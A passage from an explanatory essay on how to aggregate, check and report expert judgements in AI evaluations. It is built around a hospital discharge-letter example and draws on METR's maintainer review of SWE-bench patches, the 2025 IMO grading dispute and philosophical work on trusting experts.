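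In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weigh experts' votes without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that each letter is truly good or bad, and gives each physician two error rates, one for failing good letters and one for passing bad ones. A computer first estimates each physician's error rates as if the majority verdicts were true. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each letter is to be good, and repeats both steps with the updated estimates until they stop changing.

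Suppose 20% of letters are bad. One physician catches 90% of these and wrongly fails only 2% of good letters, while two colleagues each catch 30% and wrongly fail 5%. If the careful physician fails a letter and both colleagues pass it, the probability that the letter is bad is:

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.86

So the model's result matches the lone dissenter's verdict. But the model estimates how careful each physician is from how well their verdicts fit with everyone else's. If Physician A is the only one who knows about the rota, and keeps failing letters that the others pass, the model will estimate that A often fails good letters and will give A's objections less weight. The hospital also can't use the model with two physicians, because the table of counts supplies three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns.

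Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts have used in fields such as nuclear safety, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, and the truth should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. Experts get more weight in the combined result if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should, and those who do badly enough get no weight.

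The hospital would have to adapt this, because its physicians give verdicts rather than estimates. It could mix in old letters whose consequences it knows, including some where a patient missed treatment because of local arrangements. Physician A would do well on those, and the hospital would give A's verdicts more weight. But known answers tend to concern doses and dates, and an expert who does well on doses may be no better than others at judging whether a letter is clear. With only ten test letters, a good score could also be luck.

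The hospital can also leave the disputed letters without a single verdict and report that both physicians passed 70 letters, both failed 10, and they split on 20. A reader who thinks one physician's objection is enough to stop a letter would then count 70 as safe, while a reader who trusts any pass would count 90. The physicians' average pass rate, 80%, hides this choice. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes an AI system will make and which patients bear the risk.

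### Error to average away, or difference to keep

Good evidence supports treating disagreement between experts as error. Experts contradict themselves, and averaging their judgements removes part of that noise. Insurance experts with clear written rules agree closely, so better instructions can prevent much of the disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when information was missing but no more often when medicine had no clear answer, which suggests that many disagreements would end if the experts had the missing information.

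The case for keeping disagreement rests on examples like the boundaries ratings. When psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on the printed scale means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still somewhat over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thought this, so a company that trains a model towards the average will be following a standard that no psychiatrist on the panel holds. As psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues also argue that discussion cannot help when there is no right answer to find, and that longer joint training may only teach experts to conform.

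Neither position fits all disagreements. Asking whether an expert would change the verdict after learning a fact or rereading the instructions can often distinguish a mistake from a difference of opinion. The hospital could send each physician the disputed letters again, with the other physician's rationale and contextual facts but not their name, and ask for a new verdict. Physician B would probably fail letter 37 after reading about the nurses. If both physicians stand by their verdicts on a letter because one thinks patients should receive every detail and the other thinks long letters go unread, they have a difference of opinion that asking another ten physicians would not settle. The hospital should keep both verdicts in the record and decide openly which policy its letters will follow.

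Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their outlook before they rate anything, so that an evaluator can check whether ratings follow outlook instead of looking for outlooks afterwards to explain the ratings. They also recommend sending the most disputed items to a human for closer review when the system is in use. This precaution takes little effort, but experts can also agree on a dangerous reply, so agreement shouldn't exempt an item from review.

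### How many experts should judge each item

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can ask many experts about a few items or a few experts about many. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off by simulation. The study drew on five sets of human ratings, including social media comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. It used them to simulate human ratings and the output of two AI models, one that matched people's opinions and one that differed from them slightly. It then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference between the models, using between one and 500 raters per item.

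The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When a model only had to match the most common human answer, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five data sets, and the money was better spent on more items. When the score compared the full spread of human opinion with the model's, the smallest budgets that worked used 40 to 240 raters per item. In total, 250 to 1,000 ratings were enough. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten.

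This advice needs some caution. For the chatbot conversations, the smallest successful budget was 500 ratings with 80 raters per item, which covers only about six conversations. That may be enough to detect a difference in a simulation, but it could not represent the range of things people ask a chatbot. Also, when the full spread of opinion was compared, five to eight raters per item gave the most precise estimates of the difference between the models in four of the five data sets.

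The first simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the same people rating many items. For the toxicity data, the required number of ratings at least doubled, and on some measures it rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500. Expert evaluations are closer to the situation modeled in the follow-up, since a handful of physicians usually grade everything. However, the raters in both studies were mostly members of the public giving opinions on offensive or unsafe language, so evaluations in which experts apply written criteria may need fewer raters per item.

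The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many raters a panel needs for a reliable average. With the psychiatrists' single-rater ICC of 0.27, the panel would need 11 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80. For ratings of boundaries, it would need 42. Averaging the ratings of 42 psychiatrists would give a stable score, but they could still be applying incompatible standards.

The hospital can combine both approaches. Two physicians grade all 100 letters, which gives a pass rate and a count of disputed letters. Eight more physicians then grade a random 20 of those letters, which shows how widely opinions vary on each letter and how much physicians differ in strictness. At six minutes a letter, the first step takes 20 hours of physicians' time and the second adds 16. If the hospital can't spare the extra 16 hours, it should at least have the two physicians regrade some letters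 and explain their grades on the 20 letters they disagreed about.

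## What experts know that the record does not show

Letter 37 failed because the district's community nurses don't give intravenous drugs at weekends. This is about as easy to check as contextual knowledge gets, because the record names a nursing coordinator and a clerk could confirm the rule in a five-minute phone call. Much of what experts rely on is harder for an outsider to check, and the reasons vary.

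| What the judgement rests on | Example from an AI evaluation | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill the expert can't put into words | An investor finds an AI-written business proposal unoriginal | Nobody directly, though the investor's past choices are a clue |
| A fact about one place or organisation | A physician knows the nurses' rota | Anyone who knows whom to ask |
| Confidential information | A grader applies a competition's unpublished marking scheme | People who have the owner's permission |
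| Classified information | A weapons scientist decides whether a model's answer is dangerous | People with a security clearance |
| A professional outlook or set of values | A psychiatrist wants every reply to say that it comes from an AI | Nobody, because there is no fact to look up, only colleagues who agree or don't |

A single judgement can rest on several of these at once.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

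The classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words is *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands, for example, but hardly anyone can say which features they went by. An expert whose verdict rests on tacit knowledge will still write a rationale if required to, but it may leave out most of what produced the verdict.

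If experts' stated criteria contain what matters, anyone who learns the criteria should get better at predicting the experts' scores. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI model as the learner. Nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents, on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they decide on a score for each quality, and why they scored certain examples as they did.

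The researchers then edited a language model to imitate each expert. Model editing changes a small part of a model's internal numbers to insert specific knowledge without retraining the whole model. In one version they inserted only the expert's background, and in another they also inserted the expert's stated criteria. They counted how often the edited model's score exactly matched the expert's.

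Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for the other. The largest fall was from about 32% to 18%, and the other six were all smaller than five percentage points. With about 49 test proposals per expert on average, any one of those small falls could be chance. The overall pattern is a little less likely to be chance, because if the criteria made no difference, at least seven falls in eight changes would happen about one time in 28. Adding the experts' explanations of examples as well didn't help, as accuracy was again lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

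Lin and colleagues suggest that the scores depended partly on tacit knowledge. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. They used one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and one editing method, and a model of that size may be bad at applying a paragraph of criteria. They also collected the criteria after the scoring, so the experts may have described a tidier method than the one they had used. A fairer test would give the criteria to another human expert or to one of the much stronger models now available.

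The edited models matched the experts' scores for technical validity and specificity about a third of the time, but only 10% of the time for competitive advantage and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a reader can judge the first two from the proposal itself but needs outside knowledge to judge the other two. Market size does not quite fit this explanation, because the models matched the experts' scores for it 34% of the time, yet the paper elsewhere lists it among the qualities that often need outside knowledge.

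Some of the experts scored proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of those scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. Still, even a perfect learner could not consistently match scores that change within three months, and some of the gap between experts' reasons and their scores is probably inconsistency rather than deep skill.

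### Facts about one organisation

Gren and Dobslaw's *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (2026) draws on their experience with companies that install AI systems and gives no measurements. It distinguishes answers that are "legally correct" from answers that are "organizationally appropriate". For example, a human resources department may want certain accurate summaries of the rules always to include a note telling employees to consult the department. An employment lawyer from another firm would approve such a summary without the note. Experts who prepare a company's documents for an AI system also often discover practices that nobody had written down. Sometimes they find that senior people read the same policy differently, so a "fact" that one of them used to reach a verdict was only that person's interpretation.

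Software gives a better measured example. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the patch solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the project.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

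METR used the 68% to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 34/68, or 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. METR concluded that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

The correction is imprecise because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for the human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected score for the same 34% could be anywhere from 62% down to 42%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches and accepted them with little scrutiny. In that case the baseline is too high and the AI models' corrected scores are too low.

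Outsiders can check some of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches more easily than others. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which any competent programmer could confirm by running the software. Others failed on code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. A project writes down some of its standards, but others exist mainly in the maintainers' habits. The patch also doesn't show its history. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such patches often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. That may be one reason maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted.

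METR's figures don't show that AI models can't produce work that maintainers would accept. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgements is the more durable finding, because it held in all three projects.

Suppose a research group grades AI models by hand on tasks its own staff do, using the standard it expects of employees. One model does much better than another, although the two tie on published benchmarks.

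The group knows best what it expects of an analyst, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between the two models is quality that benchmarks miss and how much is a house style that one model happens to suit. Another research group might grade the same work and rank the models the other way round, without either group being wrong.

### Confidential information

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The threshold for a gold medal was 35. We can learn little about AI today from the score, but the dispute over who could award it depended on a document that outsiders can't see.

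The mathematicians who mark olympiad papers, called coordinators, follow a confidential marking scheme for each problem. In an online exchange a few weeks before the contest (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers argued that a fair comparison between AI and students requires marking both with the same schemes. He said AI developers should therefore already have asked the organisers to let some coordinators mark the AI's work too.

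Google DeepMind had arranged for coordinators at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to mark its model's solutions, and they used the same criteria as for students, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI had not entered (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, Axios, 2025). Three former medallists independently marked each of its model's proofs and then agreed unanimously on the score, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody had graded OpenAI's model on the official guidelines (*Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, TechRepublic).

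Former medallists can certainly tell whether a proof is right, but they lacked the process that IMO coordinators use to award marks. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a blog post by Evan Chen, who was a coordinator in both years, describes that process. Before they see any student's paper, the coordinators solve the problem themselves, list the partial results that a solution might contain, and decide how many points each is worth. Each country's team leader then argues for the students' marks, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike.

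Even the written marking scheme doesn't contain everything. In 2024 Chen's team spent a day on one problem and reached "an agreement in our head" about what two of the items meant. They struggled to write it down in a way that covered every solution and was still easy to read, so Chen spent much of several meetings explaining the two items to team leaders. In 2025 the scheme for his problem was so strict that he several times had to fetch a senior colleague to confirm it to a leader. A medallist who marked the same proof at OpenAI didn't have the scheme or that colleague to consult.

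A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any marking scheme. Both companies published their solutions, and readers who commented on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* found the ones they checked complete. But the models did not solve the sixth problem, so a one-point deduction for a gap in any of the other five proofs would have left 34 points, one short of gold. Some readers found OpenAI's proofs very hard to follow, and deciding whether a terse step is a gap takes a marker's judgement. The proofs were very probably worth 35 points, but only a coordinator could say so with the olympiad's authority.

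A coordinator's opinion did not always carry the authority of an official mark. *A brief perspective*, written by a coordinator, says that AI company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Official marks depend on the confidential schemes, the leaders' input and discussion among coordinators, whereas a verdict at the party could draw on the schemes at most. In *IMO 2025* (2025), another volunteer grader, posting as sragavan99, called claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" "misrepresentations at best" if they meant that a couple of individual graders had marked them.

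Google's official marks covered only the answers. Luong and Lockhart note that the olympiad's review did not extend to their system, its processes or the model. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the olympiad "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and any human involvement. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the methods matter. For example, a team could let a model make many attempts and submit only the best, or withdraw silently if none succeeded. Students cannot withdraw silently, because the olympiad publishes their marks even when they score zero.

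Professional evaluations have the same problem. A lawyer might fail an AI-drafted settlement offer because it is above the client's private limit. The lawyer can't put that limit in the record, so a colleague at another firm would think the offer was good.

### Classified tests

Governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Judging the answers takes people who know how such weapons work, and what makes an answer dangerous may itself be a state secret. A specialist who wrote "this is wrong because the real value is higher" would reveal secret information. The government may therefore classify the questions, answers and grades, and publish only a general conclusion or nothing at all.

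Judgements based on classified knowledge are easier to verify than tacit ones, because a second specialist with the right clearance can check them, but only inside the government. Everyone else has to take the conclusion on trust. If an agency announces that it found no serious risk, the public can't tell whether it asked a thousand searching questions or twenty easy ones. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of a model's correct answers about weapons would serve as a weapons manual, but it also shields careless tests from outside scrutiny.

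### Outlooks and values

Two experts may know the same things and still reach different verdicts because they want different things from the output. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about "boundaries" are one example. *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, by Doshi-Velez and Glassman, gives another. One clinician wants a summary of a patient's history to find chronic conditions, while another wants it to check whether a new treatment might do harm. A summary that serves the first purpose may be dangerous for the second. Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that tests before release can expose problems but can't justify confidence, so users must check each output for their own purpose. That conclusion is too strong for a hospital that tests a system on its own letters and then uses it for similar ones, but it applies well to an assistant that thousands of people will use for purposes no tester foresaw.

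*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) shows how experts' preferences get lost when they are recorded. The experts were people with lived experience of a community: 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 participants from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, two states in southern India. In hour-long workshops, they discussed AI-generated pictures of objects that matter to them, such as the guide cane that some blind people use and the Kasavu saree, a white cotton garment with a gold border. The researchers turned the discussions into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image passed only if it met every criterion.

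For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops and a co-author who had not taken part then applied the rubric to 50 new images. For guide canes, the two gave the same final verdict on only 64% of the images. If both had passed 40% of them, as the workshop leader did, they would have agreed on 52% by chance. For the other five objects they agreed on 88% to 100%, but high agreement is likely when two people fail nearly every image, and few of these images passed (none for one object).

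One criterion for the saree is that it must not contain "heavy embellishment". The workshop leader remembered that participants had accepted patterns woven into the gold border and had objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The co-author thought the criterion ruled out any embellishment. The two agreed on 58% of the images for this criterion. The missing knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since the workshop leader could explain it when asked, but it wasn't in the rubric. A hired stranger, who would know less about the project than a co-author, would presumably make such mistakes more often.

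The rubric leaves out other preferences. Devices for taking notes in braille can have an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the blind participants consistently preferred pictures that showed a braille one, partly because they want more public investment in accessible technology. The rubric accepts either. The researchers also left out criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. Someone who read only the rubric would conclude that the community has no view on keyboards or tape.

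An outsider can check whether braille keyboards exist, but not whether a picture ought to show one. At most, they can find out how many people in the community want it to. The record should therefore show which parts of a verdict are factual claims and which are preferences, because a company that reports "culturally appropriate: 40%" has mixed the two.

### Four explanations for the same entry

The hospital's record of letter 37 gives the verdict, a reason, the fact about the nurses, and a source. The source is a phone call with the nursing coordinator in March, with no document. Four different physicians could have typed the same entry.

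| What happened | Is the fact about the nurses true? | Would this physician have failed a colleague's letter with the same gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator explained the rule and the physician applied it | Yes | Yes |
| The physician misunderstood, because the coordinator was talking about the next district | No | Yes |
| The physician wants the AI project to end, looked for a fault and found a real one | Yes | No |
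| The physician skimmed the letter and made up the phone call | Only by luck | Nobody can say |

Only the first two physicians are honest, and only the first gives a verdict the hospital can use without reservation. The third is a harder case because the letter really is unsafe. The harm is in the overall results, where the AI system looks worse than the junior doctors because the same physician judges their letters more leniently. Hiding the author of each letter would help with this, but not with the second and fourth physicians.

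Longer rationales don't solve the problem, because a false reason can be as specific as a true one, and anyone can get a plausible detail about nurses' rotas from a chatbot in seconds. Honest experts may also give a reason other than the one behind their judgement, as Lin and colleagues suspected of criteria their experts wrote after scoring.

Suppose the hospital has reason to think that 17 out of 20 entries of this kind are sound. If nothing in the record separates the sound entries from the bad ones, it can only be 85% confident in each one. That may be enough to estimate the system's overall failure rate, but it is not enough to decide what to do about one letter or to tell the developer which fault to fix.

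### The case for relying on experts anyway

The philosopher John Hardwig made the best-known argument for this kind of trust in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons for a belief, then the first person has good reasons to hold that belief too, even without knowing the evidence or being able to understand it. A patient can therefore be rational in accepting a specialist's diagnosis. Patients who insist on working it out for themselves will usually end up with a worse belief, so it is sometimes rational to let someone else do the thinking.

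Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone or vouched for every part from their own knowledge. A reader who accepts only what they can personally check would have to reject that paper and most of modern science.

An evaluation that ignores judgements outsiders can't check will pass letter 37 and the patches that METR's maintainers turned down. GDPval avoided the problem by excluding work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which made its result narrower. The METR study also gives some evidence that hard-to-check judgement is more than taste. The maintainers didn't know who had written a patch, yet they accepted the human patches more often than the AI ones that had passed the same tests. They may have recognised some old patches, but that probably doesn't explain all of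 the difference.

### The case against

Hardwig's argument depends on the second person having good reasons to trust the first. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he wrote that this requires the expert to be truthful, competent, conscientious, and realistic about the limits of their competence. The physicists could judge whether their colleagues met these conditions because they had worked together, rival laboratories could repeat the measurement, and a physicist caught inventing data would lose their career.

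Outsiders may have little more than a job title to go on when they decide whether to trust an expert's verdict on AI output. The public usually doesn't know the experts' names, the developer may pay them, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from explaining their verdicts. If a verdict rests on what one physician knows about one district, there may be no other expert who could repeat it. Many of these experts also never learn whether their verdicts were right, and Kahneman and Klein found that confident intuition goes wrong without that feedback.

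Companies can also use contextual knowledge as an excuse. If a company's experts liked its product, it can answer any critic by saying that the critic doesn't know the context, and sometimes this will be true. But a buyer who accepts this reply once has no obvious reason to reject it the next time, and if the company can always give it, no evidence could count against the evaluation.

The argument against is strong when the outsider has only the judgement to go on. It is weaker when the outsider has checked something else about the expert, such as their verdicts on cases with known answers, or can find a second person who shares the context. The hospital knows that Physician 07 holds a licence and has worked in the district for 11 years. This somewhat supports a claim about the district's nurses, but it doesn't show that the phone call took place.

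How much trust an unverifiable judgement needs also depends on how it will be used. If the hospital wrongly believes Physician 07 and holds back letter 37, it loses the few minutes somebody spends rewriting a letter that was fine. If it wrongly believes a physician who passed an unsafe letter, a patient misses treatment. The hospital can therefore act on an unverifiable objection more readily than on an unverifiable approval. Developers mostly publish approvals. Outsiders who accept a claim that experts passed 95% of a system's letters are trusting the experts on every letter they passed, including the ones with a local problem that nobody on the panel knew about.

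## Making an expert's context checkable by outsiders

Outsiders can often check part of an expert's verdict even if they can't judge the rest. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a statement exoteric if a layperson can tell whether it is true, and esoteric if not. An expert's verdict usually contains both kinds. For example, the verdict on letter 37 includes an exoteric claim about the nurses' rota and an esoteric one about the harm from missed doses. Most ways of checking contextual knowledge separate out the exoteric part so that a layperson can investigate it.

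The hospital needs such checks for the 20 letters that one physician passed and the other failed. Suppose each failing verdict rests on a local fact, such as the nurses' rota. The quickest checks take a clerk a few minutes per letter, and the slowest can take months.

### Writing down the fact and its source

The hospital's record already has fields for the contextual fact and its source. For each of the 20 entries, a clerk looks for a hospital document that supports or contradicts it. The source for letter 37 is an undocumented phone call, but the clerk finds the nursing service's referral form on the intranet, which lists intravenous treatment from Monday to Friday only.

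Suppose the clerk confirms the facts behind seven of the failing verdicts in this way and finds that two others are wrong. Both came from Physician B, who moved to the district last month and had described pharmacy deliveries in the previous district. The remaining 11 verdicts rest on one physician's word. In one case, a patient's daughter mentioned in the corridor that she would be abroad during the week when the letter relies on her help. The search takes the clerk 15 minutes per letter, or five hours in total.

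A confirmed fact shows that the physician had a real reason to object, but not that the reason is serious enough to fail the letter or that the physician would have failed a colleague's letter for it. A physician who has invented an objection can name a source nobody can reach, such as a pharmacist who has since retired. The clerk can't disprove the claim, so the entry should count as unverified, however precise it sounds.

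Financial auditors have a similar problem. An auditor examining the accounts of a jeweller or an oil company usually can't value the stones or estimate the reserves, and has to rely on someone who can. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), the British edition of the international standard for this situation, is published by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator. Under it, the auditor must learn enough about the field to assess whether the expert's work is adequate. The auditor then checks that the conclusions fit the other evidence, that the assumptions and methods are reasonable, and that important source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

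It is easy to forget to check whether an expert's context is complete. A hospital's referral form may be accurate but leave out the hospital's weekend clinic for intravenous drugs, in which case a letter that sends the patient to that clinic is safe.

### Quotations that a program can check

If the source is a document, the physician can copy the exact words into the record with the file name and page number, and a program can search the file for them. The program should ignore only differences in spacing and line breaks. It can run inside the hospital, so an outsider can learn that the words occur in a confidential file without seeing the file. The outsider still has to trust that the hospital ran the program on the genuine document.

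The mathematicians of First Proof test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI-written proofs cited papers that don't contain the claimed results, even though the systems had software for checking citations. If each citation had to quote the sentence it relies on, a program could catch some of these errors before a mathematician spent time on them.

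Checking citations would not catch a solution that closely follows a paper without citing it. Several solutions to one problem followed the wording of the problem author's earlier paper line by line, including its labels, and never cited it. Finding such cases requires searching earlier work for the solution's wording.

A match shows that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the physician's claim. The referral form may go on to say that wards can arrange weekend visits by phone, or a newer form may have replaced it. Someone who wants to mislead could end the quotation before the exception. The program can make misleading quotations easier to spot by showing the whole paragraph and the document's date beside the quotation. It should also reject very short quotations, since a phrase like "Monday to Friday" probably occurs in many of the hospital's files.

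### A second expert, with and without the note

The hospital can also ask a third physician to grade a disputed letter twice. The physician enters one verdict after seeing only the letter and the patient's notes, and another after seeing the contextual fact. If the verdict changes from pass to fail, the physician agrees that the fact, if true, makes the letter unsafe. If the physician fails the letter both times, the fault is visible without local knowledge and the hospital doesn't need the contextual note. Two passes suggest that the fact is not serious enough to fail the letter. GDPval's reviewers similarly confirmed that a colleague could complete each task from the material provided.

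The note should contain the fact about the nurses and leave out the conclusion that the letter is dangerous. Even then, some people change their verdict because they think they are expected to. The hospital can measure this by mixing in a few notes that are true but irrelevant, for instance that the clinic's car park closes at six. If the third physician also changes verdicts after reading those, the other changes are weak evidence that the context mattered. The hospital should also choose this physician itself, because Physician A could pick a friend.

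The third physician's agreement adds no evidence that the note is true if the physician simply believed it. Goldman demonstrates this with probabilities. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that the weekend rule exists and that it doesn't. Physician A would report the rule 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. After A's report, the odds that the rule exists are 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. When another physician agrees, the hospital should multiply those odds by this ratio:

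P(second physician agrees, given that A reports the rule and it exists) / P(second physician agrees, given that A reports the rule and it does not exist)

A physician who believes whatever A writes will agree equally often whether or not the rule exists, say 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds that the rule exists stay at 9 to 1, even if 50 more physicians believe the note. If the second physician instead phones the nursing service, and so agrees 95% of the time if the rule exists and 20% if it doesn't, the ratio is 4.75 and the odds rise to about 43 to 1, a probability of 98%. The second physician's agreement supports the claim as long as they are more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false, even if they aren't fully independent of A.

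Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. For example, if the second physician has worked with A for years and would ignore a colleague who had often been wrong, their belief in the note is some evidence that A is reliable. The hospital would learn more by asking this physician how often A has been right. If the record shows only "second physician agrees", nobody can tell this kind of trust from politeness.

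### Reporting a failure rate of 17% to 28%

After the clerk's search, the hospital can sort its 100 letters as follows.

| Letters | Number | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians failed the letter | 10 | Yes |
| One failed it, on a fact that hospital documents confirm | 7 | Yes |
| One failed it, on that physician's word alone | 11 | Only in the higher figure |
| One failed it, on a fact that turned out to be wrong | 2 | No |
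| Both passed the letter | 70 | No |

The lower figure is 10 + 7 = 17 letters and the higher one is 17 + 11 = 28, so the hospital reports a failure rate of 17% to 28% and marks 11 letters as unverified. Before the search, the range based on the physicians' verdicts alone was 10% to 30%.

The two ends of the range suit different decisions. If the hospital is deciding whether to send letters without a physician reading them first, it should plan for a 28% failure rate, because an unverified objection may well be right. If its contract with the developer provides for a refund when more than 25% of letters fail, it can't fairly claim one yet. The midpoint, 22.5%, would be a bad summary because the hospital has no evidence that about half of the unverified objections are sound.

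Counting the seven letters as failures assumes that the confirmed facts are serious enough to fail a letter, which the third physician's second verdict can support. The range also covers only these 100 letters. If they are a random sample of the system's work, chance adds roughly seven points below the lower figure and nine above the higher one, so the system's long-run failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Some of the 70 letters that both physicians passed may also contain a local problem that neither knew about, and somebody would have to check a sample of those letters to find out.

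### Questioning by an opposing expert

The developer of the letter system has good reason to look for weaknesses in a physician's objections, so the developer's medical adviser is well placed to question the physician. With the decision-maker present, the adviser asks who told the physician the fact and when, what would change the physician's mind, and whether the physician has ever passed a colleague's letter with the same gap. At 20 minutes per letter for three people, the 11 unverified letters would take 11 person-hours.

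American courts question expert witnesses in this way, but a judge first decides whether the jury may hear the witness. Rule 702 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) requires the side that calls the expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge doesn't have to find that the expert is right, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify if their methods are reliable. According to the official notes on the rule, judges exclude expert testimony only in exceptional cases.

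Experience can be a sufficient basis for expert testimony. The notes mention a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff, and suggest asking whether others in that field would accept the tester's preparation. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how it applies to the facts of the case. A judge who allows the testimony must do more than take "the expert's word for it".

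The best-known statement of this principle comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *GE v Joiner* (1997). LSU's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* describes the plaintiff as a longtime electrician for a city in Georgia. He had worked with transformer oils that contained toxic chemicals called PCBs, and he developed lung cancer. He had smoked and had a family history of cancer, so he argued that the PCBs had promoted the disease.

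In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, the plaintiff's experts cited four studies of workers. Two did not suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer. The third concerned a particular type of mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other substances that can cause cancer. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court found that this was within the judge's discretion. It held that no rule requires a court to admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it").

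The objection to letter 37 would probably pass this test, because the rota connects it to the facts of the case. Suppose a physician fails another letter because "in my experience, patients from this estate don't read letters like this". The physician may know the estate well, but only their word connects that experience to this letter. Questioning them may supply the connection, for instance if they can describe five patients who misunderstood the same wording.

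The hospital shouldn't copy the courts completely. If it excluded all 11 unverified objections, it would report a failure rate of 17%, which would benefit the developer. In court, excluding testimony hurts the side that relies on it. In an evaluation, the comparable side is whoever claims the letters are safe, so applying Rule 702 strictly would also mean asking for the grounds of the passing verdicts.

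A layperson who can't follow the medicine may still learn something from watching the exchange. If one expert answers every objection and the other never answers the first one's points, Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies because a well-coached witness can give them too. Questioning is also a weak check on the 11 facts that rest on one person's word, because a confident physician can answer every question about a phone call that never took place.

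### Sealing an answer in advance

Sealing the local facts in advance can show whether a physician found a fault in the letter and then went looking for a fact to support it, which questioning can't easily do. Before the AI system drafts any letters, Physician A lists everything about the district that a discharge letter has to respect, including the nurses' weekend rule. A program turns the list into a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the text. The hospital publishes the hash at once and the list after the grading. Anybody can then run the same program on the list and check that the result matches the published hash.

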